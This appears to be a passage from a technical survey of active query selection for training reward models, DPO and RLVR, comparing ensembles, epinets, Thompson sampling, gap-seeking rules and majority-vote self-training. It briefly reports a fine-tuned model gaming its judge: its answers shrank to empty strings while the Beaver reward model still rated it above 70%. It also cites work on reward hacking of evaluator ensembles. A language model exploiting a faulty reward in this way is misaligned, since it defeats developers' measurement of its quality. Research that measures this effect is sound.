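Gleave and Irving built an ensemble from one pretrained model with 417 million parameters. For each member, they copied the model, gave it a new, randomly initialised final layer, and fine-tuned the whole copy on a random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice.

Gleave and Irving tested three ways of choosing which comparisons to label, using data on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. At each step, the system drew 16 comparisons at random from a pool of about 93,000 and requested a label for one, until it had 4,096 labels. It chose the comparison with the least certain prediction, the one with the highest variance across the ensemble, or the one to which a randomly picked ensemble member gave the highest reward. Over five runs, none of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model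 than random querying.

To find out why, they trained a model on the full dataset and used it to supply the labels. This gave them the true probability of each answer, so they could compare the ensemble's variance with its actual error. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but calibration covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

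The test may also have left little room for any rule to outperform the others. A model of this size trained on the full dataset agreed with people on only 62% of held-out comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Gleave and Irving add that they studied one narrow task, in which random querying may be unusually strong, and that creating new pairs of summaries might be more informative than choosing from existing ones.

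### Why members with the same body may err together

Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble failed because its members all came from one pretrained model and stayed too similar. Suppose the pretrained model associates length with quality, and three members predict rewards of 4.8, 5.0 and 5.2 for a long answer that deserves a 3. Their standard deviation is only 0.2, but their average is too high by 2. A rule based on disagreement would give this answer low priority, so the agent would probably not request the reward that could correct all three members.

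Each ensemble member's error is the sum of a part that all members share and a part of its own. Disagreement measures only the second part. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the same result for panels of AI judges, where a shared error moves the average without causing disagreement.

Adding members helps less than one might expect. According to a formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), if the errors of m members all have a correlation of η with each other, the ensemble is only as accurate as

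m / (1 + η(m − 1))

independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, ten members are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of members is worth more than two.

The best evidence that pretraining causes shared errors comes from *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023). At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models. Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, but they differed in how they scored the answer that one of them had ranked highest in a set of new answers. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as that model also overrated the answer, while those with other seeds scored it significantly lower.

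Eisenstein and colleagues studied how language models exploit faulty rewards, and found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds gave more reliable rewards than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. But all members of an ensemble shared some errors, such as giving a high score to a long reply that did not address the request. The researchers did not use the ensembles to choose queries.

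Using models from different companies may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their designs and developers differed.

### Epistemic neural networks

Pretraining many large models takes too much compute for most purposes. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to represent epistemic uncertainty with less compute. The paper's example is a network that gives a drawing equal chances of being labelled a rabbit or a duck, either because people are split or because the network has seen too few labels.

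Predicting two people's labels at once separates these cases. If people are evenly split, each of the four combinations has a probability of 25%. If people all agree but the network hasn't learned which animal they see, "rabbit, rabbit" and "duck, duck" each have a probability of 50%. An ordinary network can't express the second case, because it treats the two labels as independent and multiplies their probabilities.

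An epistemic neural network has an additional input, a random number or list of numbers z called the epistemic index. In one design,

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

where x is the input, μ is an ordinary base network, φ(x) is the embedding from its body, and σ is a small added network, the epinet. To measure its uncertainty about x, the agent draws many values of z and looks at how much the output varies. An ensemble is a special case in which z is the number of the member to use.

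The initial variation across values of z comes from a prior network, a part of the epinet with random weights that never change. The rest of the epinet is trainable. Suppose the prior network adds 2 to the reward of some type of answer for one value of z and subtracts 2 for another. Training on labels for such answers makes the rest of the epinet cancel these amounts, so the outputs for the two values of z converge. For types of answer without labels, nothing cancels these amounts, so the outputs remain different.

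The agent runs the large body only once per input, however many values of z it draws. On a standard image-recognition dataset, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using less computation than two networks. However, errors can still be shared across values of z because they all use the same embedding. If the body gives two answers the same embedding, the epinet cannot distinguish between them.

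*Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2022) responded directly to the negative result. Osband, Asghari and colleagues, including Irving, fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 100 million parameters, on standard text-classification tasks. At each step, the system considered 40 examples and trained on the four with the highest priority. When it used an epinet and set priority by epistemic uncertainty, it needed only about half the labels to match ordinary training. It did much worse with the same epinet and randomly chosen examples, so much of the gain came from how the examples were selected.

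Information gain and variance worked equally well as criteria. Entropy, which also favours ambiguous examples, never reached the accuracy of ordinary training on the largest task shown in detail. Ordinary ensembles and dropout also saved labels, though they needed more computation. These results come from classification tasks, not reward models.

### Two ways to choose a pair of answers

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied the idea to reward models. For each request, a small language model, Gemini Nano, writes 100 answers, and the agent chooses two for a rater to compare. The reward model is an ensemble of ten small heads attached to Gemini Nano's main layers, which stay frozen. Training pulls each head towards its own random starting weights so that the heads remain different.

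With passive querying, the standard practice, the rater sees two answers drawn at random from the language model. Infomax instead picks the pair for which the heads' predicted choice probabilities have the highest variance, the criterion that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. Double Thompson sampling works as follows:

1. The agent picks a head at random and takes the answer to which that head gives the highest reward.
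2. It picks a head at random again and takes that head's favourite.
3. If the two answers are the same, it repeats the second step, up to 30 times, and then takes a random second answer.

The following example, with two heads and four answers, shows the difference.

| Answer | Reward from head 1 | Reward from head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 0 | −4 |
| D | −4 | 0 |

Infomax picks C and D, because one head gives C a 98% chance of winning and the other gives it 2%. The heads disagree less about A and B, giving A a 73% and a 27% chance. But both heads score C and D low, so the chatbot would never use either answer. Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, because each gets the highest score from one head. Like Lindner and colleagues' method for robots, it asks only about options that could plausibly be the best.

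### Ten times fewer queries with a frozen language model

In these experiments, a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro replaced human raters. Its choices were noisy. When it judged the same pair of answers twice, it chose the same one only 62% of the time on average. The language model itself never changed. In the final test, the agent used its reward model to pick the best of 100 answers, and the simulated rater compared this answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.

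Double Thompson sampling performed best, averaged over five runs. It needed only about a tenth as many queries to perform as well as passive querying did after 30,000 queries. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to queries about answers already known to be poor. They also tried using a single reward model, with no measure of uncertainty, to choose answers with high predicted rewards. This did better than passive querying but clearly worse than double Thompson sampling.

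The comparison did not include an agent that had the ensemble but asked at random, so averaging ten heads could account for some of the gain, though probably not much. After 40,000 queries, the ensemble was hardly better than a single reward model at predicting individual choices. It was much better at joint predictions, where a measure of epistemic uncertainty should help. Infomax also used an ensemble, so averaging doesn't explain why double Thompson sampling beat it.

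The best pair to ask about also depends on what the labels are for. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a similar ensemble to collect data for training both reward models and chatbots. Its two new rules, designed to find pairs with a large difference in quality, did better overall than infomax and double Thompson sampling. One rule pairs the answer that a random head scores highest with the answer that another random head scores lowest. In the example above, it might compare A with C, although both heads already give A a more than 99% chance of winning. Such a label provides almost no information about the reward, but it gives the chatbot a clear example of a better and a worse answer.

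### Fewer than 20,000 choices against 200,000

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also trained the language model, a nine-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The requests covered writing, coding, mathematics and many other subjects, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. They measured performance as the average probability, over 1,000 new requests, that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

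They compared four algorithms that differ in when the models change and how the agent picks pairs.

| Algorithm | When training takes place | Pair shown to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all choices are in | Two random answers from the starting model |
| Periodic | From scratch after every 25,600 choices | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 choices | Two random answers out of 16 from the current model |
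| Information-directed | After every 64 choices | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance in predicted choice |

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline training with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that one million choices would match offline training with one billion. They extrapolated from curves fitted to the results, which assumes that the offline curve keeps its shape up to 5,000 times as many choices as they tested.

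The tenfold saving comes from several changes together. Online training alone was much better than offline training, partly because the rater judges answers from a model that keeps improving. The online algorithm also trains the language model on more pairs per request, including the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

Online training also depends on a small adjustment, the affirmative nudge. If the reward model gives an answer a probability p of beating another, the training signal for that answer is

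p − ½ + ε

where ε is a small positive number. With p = 0.7 and no nudge, the signals for the better and worse answers are 0.2 and −0.2. If ε were 0.05, they would be 0.25 and −0.15. Without the nudge, performance eventually collapsed. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model avoided the collapse but gave worse results. The reward model was important too, since training the language model directly on the choices was only somewhat better than offline training.

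The difference between the online and information-directed algorithms shows the effect of query selection, in what is close to a fair comparison with random querying. Both algorithms generate 16 answers per request and update the main reward model in the same way. The information-directed algorithm adds an ensemble of 100 heads, each with its own prior network, but uses it only to choose pairs, so averaging over the ensemble cannot explain the gain. Its main reward model also has a larger head, but a larger head did not help the other algorithms.

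Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and query selection each bring very large savings. But they give the tenfold figure only for the two together, so that figure does not measure the effect of query selection alone.

Their examples suggest one reason why selection helps. When the model was asked whether a comment was positive or negative, its answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A choice between these two reveals almost nothing, and the variance criterion ranked this pair last. It ranked "positive" and "Neutral." first. Random querying will often waste a label on two answers that mean the same thing. A simple filter for near-duplicates might therefore capture part of the gain without measuring uncertainty, but Asghari and colleagues did not test one.

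The chosen pair may also help train the language model directly. In online training, the language model learns from the two answers the rater saw, as well as from other pairs. If the information-directed algorithm does the same, a pair of clearly different answers may be better training material, apart from what the rater's choice adds to the reward model.

### How much the starting model matters

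*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating the uncertainty of a reward model:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen body
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify every layer
- dropout, applied 20 times just before the final layer of a fully fine-tuned model
- a single linear head with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty

The linear head uses nearly the same formula as Zhang and colleagues' labelling method. The head's uncertainty is high for answers whose embeddings point in directions the labelled pairs have not covered.

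Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward, so two members of an ensemble can agree on every comparison while one scores every answer 10 points higher than the other. The standard deviation of their rewards would then be about 7 for every answer, without reflecting any meaningful disagreement. *RewardUQ* and Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each member to keep its rewards centred on zero. Infomax avoids the problem by measuring the variance of choice probabilities instead of rewards.

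The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on one of the three datasets. The starting model's size and prior training made more difference than the method. The linear head and the ensemble of heads, which leave the body frozen, did much better on models that had already been tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. On general-purpose language models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change the body. A frozen body can only support useful uncertainty estimates if its embeddings already capture what makes one answer better than another. *RewardUQ* points out that most earlier studies started from general-purpose models and could probably have done better.

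These rankings do not show which method would choose the best queries. *RewardUQ* gives each answer a range of plausible rewards and counts a prediction as confident if the ranges of the two answers do not overlap. With T correct and F incorrect predictions, of which CT and CF are confident, the score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident about 40 of those 80 and four of the 20 it gets wrong. It scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37. A model that makes the same predictions but is confident about all of them scores higher, at 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40, even though it would be useless for choosing queries by uncertainty. *RewardUQ* acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs, and it deliberately does not test the estimates in actual training.

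### Why the results differ

A shared body can't be the whole reason for Gleave and Irving's negative result. Choosing queries with Dwaracherla and colleagues' ensemble worked even though all its heads used one frozen body, whereas Gleave and Irving's ensemble members could change their own copies of the body during fine-tuning.

Another possible reason is that the later reward models used either prior networks or regularisation towards different starting weights to keep their members different from one another, while Gleave and Irving's ensemble used neither. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because ordinary ensembles and dropout also reduced the number of labels needed in Osband and colleagues' experiments with BERT.

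The choice of candidates may matter more. Gleave and Irving's system picked from 16 ready-made comparisons at a time. An agent with 16 answers to a request can form 120 pairs, and one with 100 answers can form 4,950, so it can avoid near-duplicates and concentrate on good answers. This may not always be enough, since *Random Is Hard to Beat* questions how much selection adds when a strong model already supplies good candidates. That paper's setting is direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model.

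The experiments also measured different things. Gleave and Irving tested whether the reward model predicted choices between typical summaries. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested whether it could find the best of 100 answers, which depends mostly on its accuracy for very good answers. Double Thompson sampling concentrates on those answers, so it might have no advantage when the test compares typical ones.

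No study has changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is still unknown. It is also unclear whether the large savings would hold with human raters. Gleave and Irving used real human choices, while both later studies of reward models used a simulated rater that exactly follows the Bradley-Terry formula assumed by the agent's reward model. People can be inconsistent in ways the formula does not describe, and an agent that looks for disagreement may select those cases more often.

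## Active selection against random selection in preference tuning

Developers can also train a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced the usual method, known as DPO. Each training example is a request with two answers, one that the rater chose and one that the rater rejected. DPO makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and it measures both probabilities against those of the starting model so that training doesn't move the model too far. The language model itself then implies a reward for every answer:

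r(x,y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to request x, π₀(y|x) is that probability in the starting model, and β is a constant. If β is 0.1, and training has made the chosen answer 20 times as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely, the answers' implicit rewards are 0.30 and −0.07. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this gap of 0.37 into a probability P of 59% that a rater would make the same choice. As with reward models, each example changes the model with a strength of 1 − P.

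In DPO, a query therefore provides both information about what people want and an example to train on, but the pair that gives the most information may be a bad training example.

### Looking for confident mistakes

In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) proposed a two-stage rule. The agent first ranks requests by the entropy of its answers, which it estimates by writing several answers to each request and averaging −ln π(y|x). It then writes two answers to each of the top requests and asks about the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward.

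The first stage tends to favour requests that need long answers, because every word adds to the entropy of the whole answer. The second stage selects the pairs the model is most certain about, to find any that it has in the wrong order. With a gap of 3, the update strength is 0.95 if the rater disagrees with the model and 0.05 if the rater agrees.

That is risky because a pair with no gap always has a strength of 0.5, so pairs with large gaps produce stronger updates on average only if the model gets more than half of them wrong. If it gets 70% of the pairs with a gap of 3 right, their average strength is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32. However, two answers with no gap may also be nearly identical, in which case raising one and lowering the other mostly cancels out.

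Choosing pairs by the gap alone beat random selection in Muldrew and colleagues' experiments, which trained two models of about 800 million parameters, with GPT-4 as the rater and nine runs per rule. On film reviews, it gave a win rate of 82% against the starting model after 256 labels, compared with 76% for random pairs. After 768 labels, the rates were 90% and 88%. On summaries, the win rate against human-written ones was 60% after 512 labels, compared with 56% for random pairs. Choosing requests by entropy alone was never more than two points better than random. No rule had an advantage at 128 labels, as expected, because the model is still identical to its starting point when those labels are chosen, so every gap is zero.

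### The same rule with stronger models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues) tested the full two-stage rule on four newer models with roughly 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma-2B, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B). Each run had 625 training steps and drew on 10,000 examples from one of three datasets, which covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions (UltraFeedback). The current model wrote the answers, and the two-stage rule and random selection had the same number of labels.

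Some runs used a reward model as the judge. DeBERTa is small and easy to fool, Skywork is strong and has 8 billion parameters, and Beaver specialises in safety. Other runs used one of three sizes of GPT-5. The win rate is the share of answers that the judge preferred to the starting model's. Oh and colleagues also measured capability as the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

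The table shows seven of their 27 comparisons. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the capability changes are in percentage points.

| Dataset and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Capability, random | Capability, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 | +0.06 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.35 | −0.39 |
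| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.56 | −0.36 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 | −9.42 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 45.9% | 53.4% | −10.44 | −0.68 |

Active selection brought no consistent gain over random selection, which had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 comparisons, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. With the largest model, active selection hardly improved on the starting point.

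Oh and colleagues see one possible use for active selection, preventing collapse. With Beaver as the judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.55 points of capability with random pairs and gained 0.06 with active selection. But the random runs had a standard deviation of 15.9, which is consistent with one of the three runs losing about 28 points and the other two barely changing. Similar losses appear in six of the 27 comparisons for random pairs and in three for active selection. If each comes from a single failed run, random pairs failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three, a difference that could easily be chance. All three failures with active selection were on UltraFeedback, so active selection doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

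A model can have a high win rate even when its answers have collapsed. In one case, Gemma-2B's average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 steps, and by step 500 all 16 sampled answers were empty. Beaver's win rate for this model was above 70%.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, because the agent has to write and score many extra answers. The settings suggest about 64 pairs per cycle, so the extra time would be less than three seconds per label on one graphics processor. If the rule saved any labels, that delay would be trivial compared with a person taking five minutes over each comparison.

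Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that random pairs of their answers are enough for preference tuning. The number of labels may also matter. Muldrew and colleagues stopped at 768, and their rule's lead on film reviews was already shrinking. The newer experiments test only one active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters. That rule uses no ensemble, so its failure is weak evidence against criteria based on epistemic uncertainty.

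### Pairs with a large difference in quality

Melikidze and colleagues tested such criteria, using an epistemic neural network to estimate each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Thirty language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters answered about 60,000 requests. Each selection rule picked one pair of answers per request, and a large language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Melikidze and colleagues then used the pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

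Two of the rules, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, come from research on dueling bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks two options, sees which one wins and tries to find the best option. MaxMinLCB selects the answer with the highest worst-case chance of beating any rival, and pairs it with the rival it is least sure to beat. Infomax selects the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.

Melikidze and colleagues' own two rules are designed to select pairs of answers that differ greatly in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs a plausible best answer with a plausible worst one. DeltaUCB picks the pair whose gap would be largest if the better answer were as good, and the worse one as bad, as the uncertainty allows. For comparison, DeltaQwen always pairs an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a tiny Qwen model, on the assumption that the large model's answer is better.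 It needs no rater or measure of uncertainty.

The DPO column gives the gain in average score across four benchmarks, from a starting score of 0.506. The last column gives the reward model's gain on a separate benchmark, from a starting score of 0.290.

| Rule | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Gain with DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
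| Infomax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The two dueling-bandit rules found excellent answers, as designed, but paired them with other excellent answers, and the chatbot learned less than it did from random pairs. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, older models, whose quality is erratic and therefore hard to predict. Either of the rules that seek a large quality gap between the two answers trained a better chatbot with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs than random selection did with 60,000.

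The gap seems to matter more than the uncertainty estimate, because DeltaQwen had the largest gain with DPO. The active rules also had two advantages that the label count doesn't include. Their ensemble was built on a model already trained extensively as a reward model, and Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmarks. When they repeated the two gap-seeking rules five times, the average gains with DPO were 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the gain from random pairs. The reward models' average gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, level with random pairs. The repeats make any advantage in reward modelling doubtful, although they may have used settings chosen for DPO.

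The advantage of active selection over random pairs also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a relative of DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and the two gap-seeking rules gained 0.181 and 0.175, but results varied by about 0.015 between runs. With IPO, another relative, random pairs gained 0.123 and the two rules gained 0.158 and 0.126. Infomax ruined the model when used with IPO, lowering the score by 0.264.

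Selection took only 32 hours of GPU time. Generating all the answers took about 600 hours, and scoring them took about another 600, although in normal use the judge would score only the selected pairs. Random selection needs two answers per request instead of thirty. A smaller pool of models can work if it is varied. In one test of double reverse Thompson sampling, the five largest and five smallest models together gave a gain of 0.090, compared with 0.112 for all thirty. The 15 largest models alone gave only 0.017, presumably because their answers were too similar in quality.

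### Why the most uncertain pair can be a bad example

When two answers are almost equally good, the preference label is nearly random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater picks the better answer 95% of the time if the rewards differ by 3, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. DPO then trains the model to favor the worse answer in nearly half of the pairs with the smaller difference. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) found that 5,000 pairs with judge scores at least 3 apart trained a better model than 5,000 pairs with scores 1 apart, and gives this explanation for the result.

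Even a correct label can do harm, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose both start at −10, and training lowers the chosen answer to −12 and the rejected one to −15. The loss improves, but the chosen answer becomes about seven times less likely. The probability that both answers lose moves to other answers, which may be worse. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement and traces it to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly. In one experiment, DPO training meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented this drop.

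A larger quality gap between the paired answers helps only up to a point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the work behind DeltaQwen, compares 21 datasets and finds that performance rises with the gap and then levels off. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the best and worst of 200 answers gave a win rate about three points lower than pairing answers two standard deviations above and below the mean.

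*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues for training on pairs with a small gap, since they produce larger updates. This appears to contradict the studies above, but they measure quality with an outside judge, whereas this gap is in the model's own implicit reward. The two gaps can differ widely. If one answer is clearly better and the model has not yet learned to prefer it, the quality gap is large and the implicit gap is small. Such a pair is a good choice under both arguments, because its label is reliable and it produces a large update. However, the agent has to recognise such pairs before it has their labels, which is difficult.

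Discarding every close pair may also be a mistake. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) confirms that close pairs slow DPO and worsen its results, but cites evidence that removing difficult pairs can lower scores on truthfulness tests.

### The case for asking about near-ties

For a reward model, close pairs can be the best ones to ask about. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a model that puts every pair in the right order. From the labels so far, the model estimates the difference in reward between the two answers, with a margin of error. If the estimated gap is larger than the margin of error, the order is settled and another label for that pair adds little. The agent should therefore ask about the pair with the most remaining uncertainty:

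remaining uncertainty = margin of error − estimated gap

DeltaUCB in effect adds the same two quantities instead of subtracting one from the other. In the following example, each of four requests has one pair of answers.

| Request | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Error minus gap | Error plus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax question | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 4.5 |
| Birthday poem | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
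| Short email | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pasta recipe | 4.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 5.0 |

A rule based only on the margin of error would select the tax question, although it is already clear which of its two answers ranks higher. A rule based on the smallest gap would select the email, where there is little left to learn. Zhao and Jun's rule selects the poem, and DeltaUCB selects the recipe.

Zhao and Jun prove that the choice between margin of error and remaining uncertainty can matter a great deal. As with bandit arms, settling a pair with a gap of m takes roughly 1/m² labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. An agent that follows the margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly, so it uses about 10,000 labels before the hard pair has the 100 it needs. An agent that follows remaining uncertainty stops requesting labels for each easy pair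 once that pair is settled, so it needs only about 200 in total. These figures ignore constant factors.

They tested the rule on Anthropic's dataset of choices about helpful and harmless answers, training a linear reward head on a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 runs, the head predicted held-out choices more accurately when trained with this rule than with random querying or four other active rules. Asking about the smallest gap worked slowly at first but nearly caught up later. A standard method from experimental design, which spreads queries over different kinds of pairs, started well but fell behind later.

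The reward models also had to pick the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new requests. According to two independent judges, Zhao and Jun's rule led to better picks than all five alternatives, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

Choosing queries only by the smallest gap works poorly. Zhao and Jun tested a more elaborate algorithm of theirs against the same five alternatives on artificial data, and the smallest-gap rule did much worse than any other rule, including random querying. The close pairs all resembled each other, so the agent learned little about other pairs.

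Near-ties take many queries to settle, even though choosing the worse answer loses little reward. The loss with a gap of 0.1 is a tenth of the loss with a gap of 1. Zhao and Jun's theory also assumes that no pair is exactly tied. If people have no preference, as with the direction of the cup's handle, the margin of error may never fall below the estimated gap, and the agent can keep asking about the same pair.

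### An accurate reward model or useful training pairs

In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, DeltaQwen produced the best chatbot but by far the worst reward model, probably because answers from only two language models vary too little to train a good one. Infomax was worse than random pairs for DPO on all four sets of requests, but slightly better for reward models on three of them.

A reward model needs training data where its ranking might be wrong. A close pair can be informative there even if its label is noisy, because the model averages over many labels. DPO instead changes what the chatbot writes, and it works best when the chosen answer is clearly better.

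The conflict is only partial, since the rules that seek large gaps trained reward models at least about as good as those trained on random pairs. How much near-ties matter also depends on the test, and Zhao and Jun's accuracy measure gives a near-tie the same weight as an obvious choice. They did not train a chatbot with their reward models, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve a chatbot.

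A developer might be able to combine the two approaches. The agent could query the rater about the pairs with the most remaining uncertainty, and the finished reward model could then select large-gap pairs for DPO and label them without a rater. Any mistakes in the reward model would carry over into the chatbot's training, so this would need testing against simply asking the rater about large-gap pairs.

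## Buying reliable labels during reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems that have a correct answer, such as maths problems. Once a developer knows the answer, a program can mark any number of attempts at no further cost, whereas someone has to judge each attempt at a poem or an email because neither has a single correct version. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) notes that obtaining the correct answers is the expensive part, especially in fields that need experts, such as medicine and finance.

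In this setting, a query obtains the correct answer to one problem, and that answer is used to reward every attempt the model makes at it. For the other problems, the model's most common answer can serve as the label without a query. The query rule therefore determines which problems get reliable labels, and the rest may stay in training with wrong ones.

### Advantages within a group of answers

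The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each problem, often eight. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. GRPO then turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

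### Majority votes that reinforce themselves

With a majority vote, the training program treats the most common of the eight answers as correct. A method called TTRL trains a model entirely on such votes. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this does to a single problem. If a share p of the model's answers agrees with the vote, an ideal update changes that share to

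p·w / (p·w + 1 − p)

where w is a number above 1 that depends on how far each update may move the model. With w = 2, a share of 40% rises to 57%, then 73%, then 84%. Real updates cover only part of this distance, but in the same direction. He and colleagues prove that the model ends up always giving the answer that had the majority at the start, provided the majority never changes. The formula is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

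In one study, researchers trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as rewarding correct answers. Later, the reward from the votes kept rising while the model's accuracy on new problems fell. Nearly every setting they tried ended this way, and the most stable ones only delayed the collapse to about 1,000 training steps. In a separate test, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its own confidence as the reward. Training changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct on only three problems. On the other 22, it only raised the model's confidence in the answer it already preferred.

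A model's growing confidence in its original answers can't fully explain a collapse, though. A model that always gave its original majority answer would usually score higher than it did before training, because a vote tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) points to effects between problems, since the collapse depends strongly on how many problems the model trains on. He and colleagues also found that models trained on small sets of problems avoid collapse. What a model learns from one problem can change its answers to others, for better or worse. In one of their tests, training on problems where the model favoured wrong answers led it to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong.

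Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, found that the share of correct votes kept falling before performance dropped, so training was turning right votes into wrong ones. Training stayed stable when they left out every problem with a wrong vote. Doing this requires knowing the correct answer to every problem, but the result confirms that wrong votes cause the collapse.

### The corrective advantage gap

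Some wrong votes mislead training more than others. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculate the advantages of a group twice, once from the correct answer and once from the vote. The corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two lists:

gap = √( Σ (A_correct − A_vote)² )

In one example, the model has to work out how many games a player lost. Two attempts gave the answer 3, two gave 4, one gave 10, one gave 6 and two gave no answer. The result of the vote was 3, but the correct answer is 6.

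| Answer | Attempts | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the correct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.73 | −0.38 | −2.11 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.58 | 2.65 | 3.22 |
| All others | 5 | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0.20 |

The squared differences of the eight attempts add up to 19.5, so the gap is 4.41. Wang and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the eight answers pull the model in unrelated directions with equal strength, the cosine of the angle between the vote's update and the correct answer's update is 1 − gap²/16. Here it is −0.22, so the vote moves the model slightly away from where the correct answer would move it.

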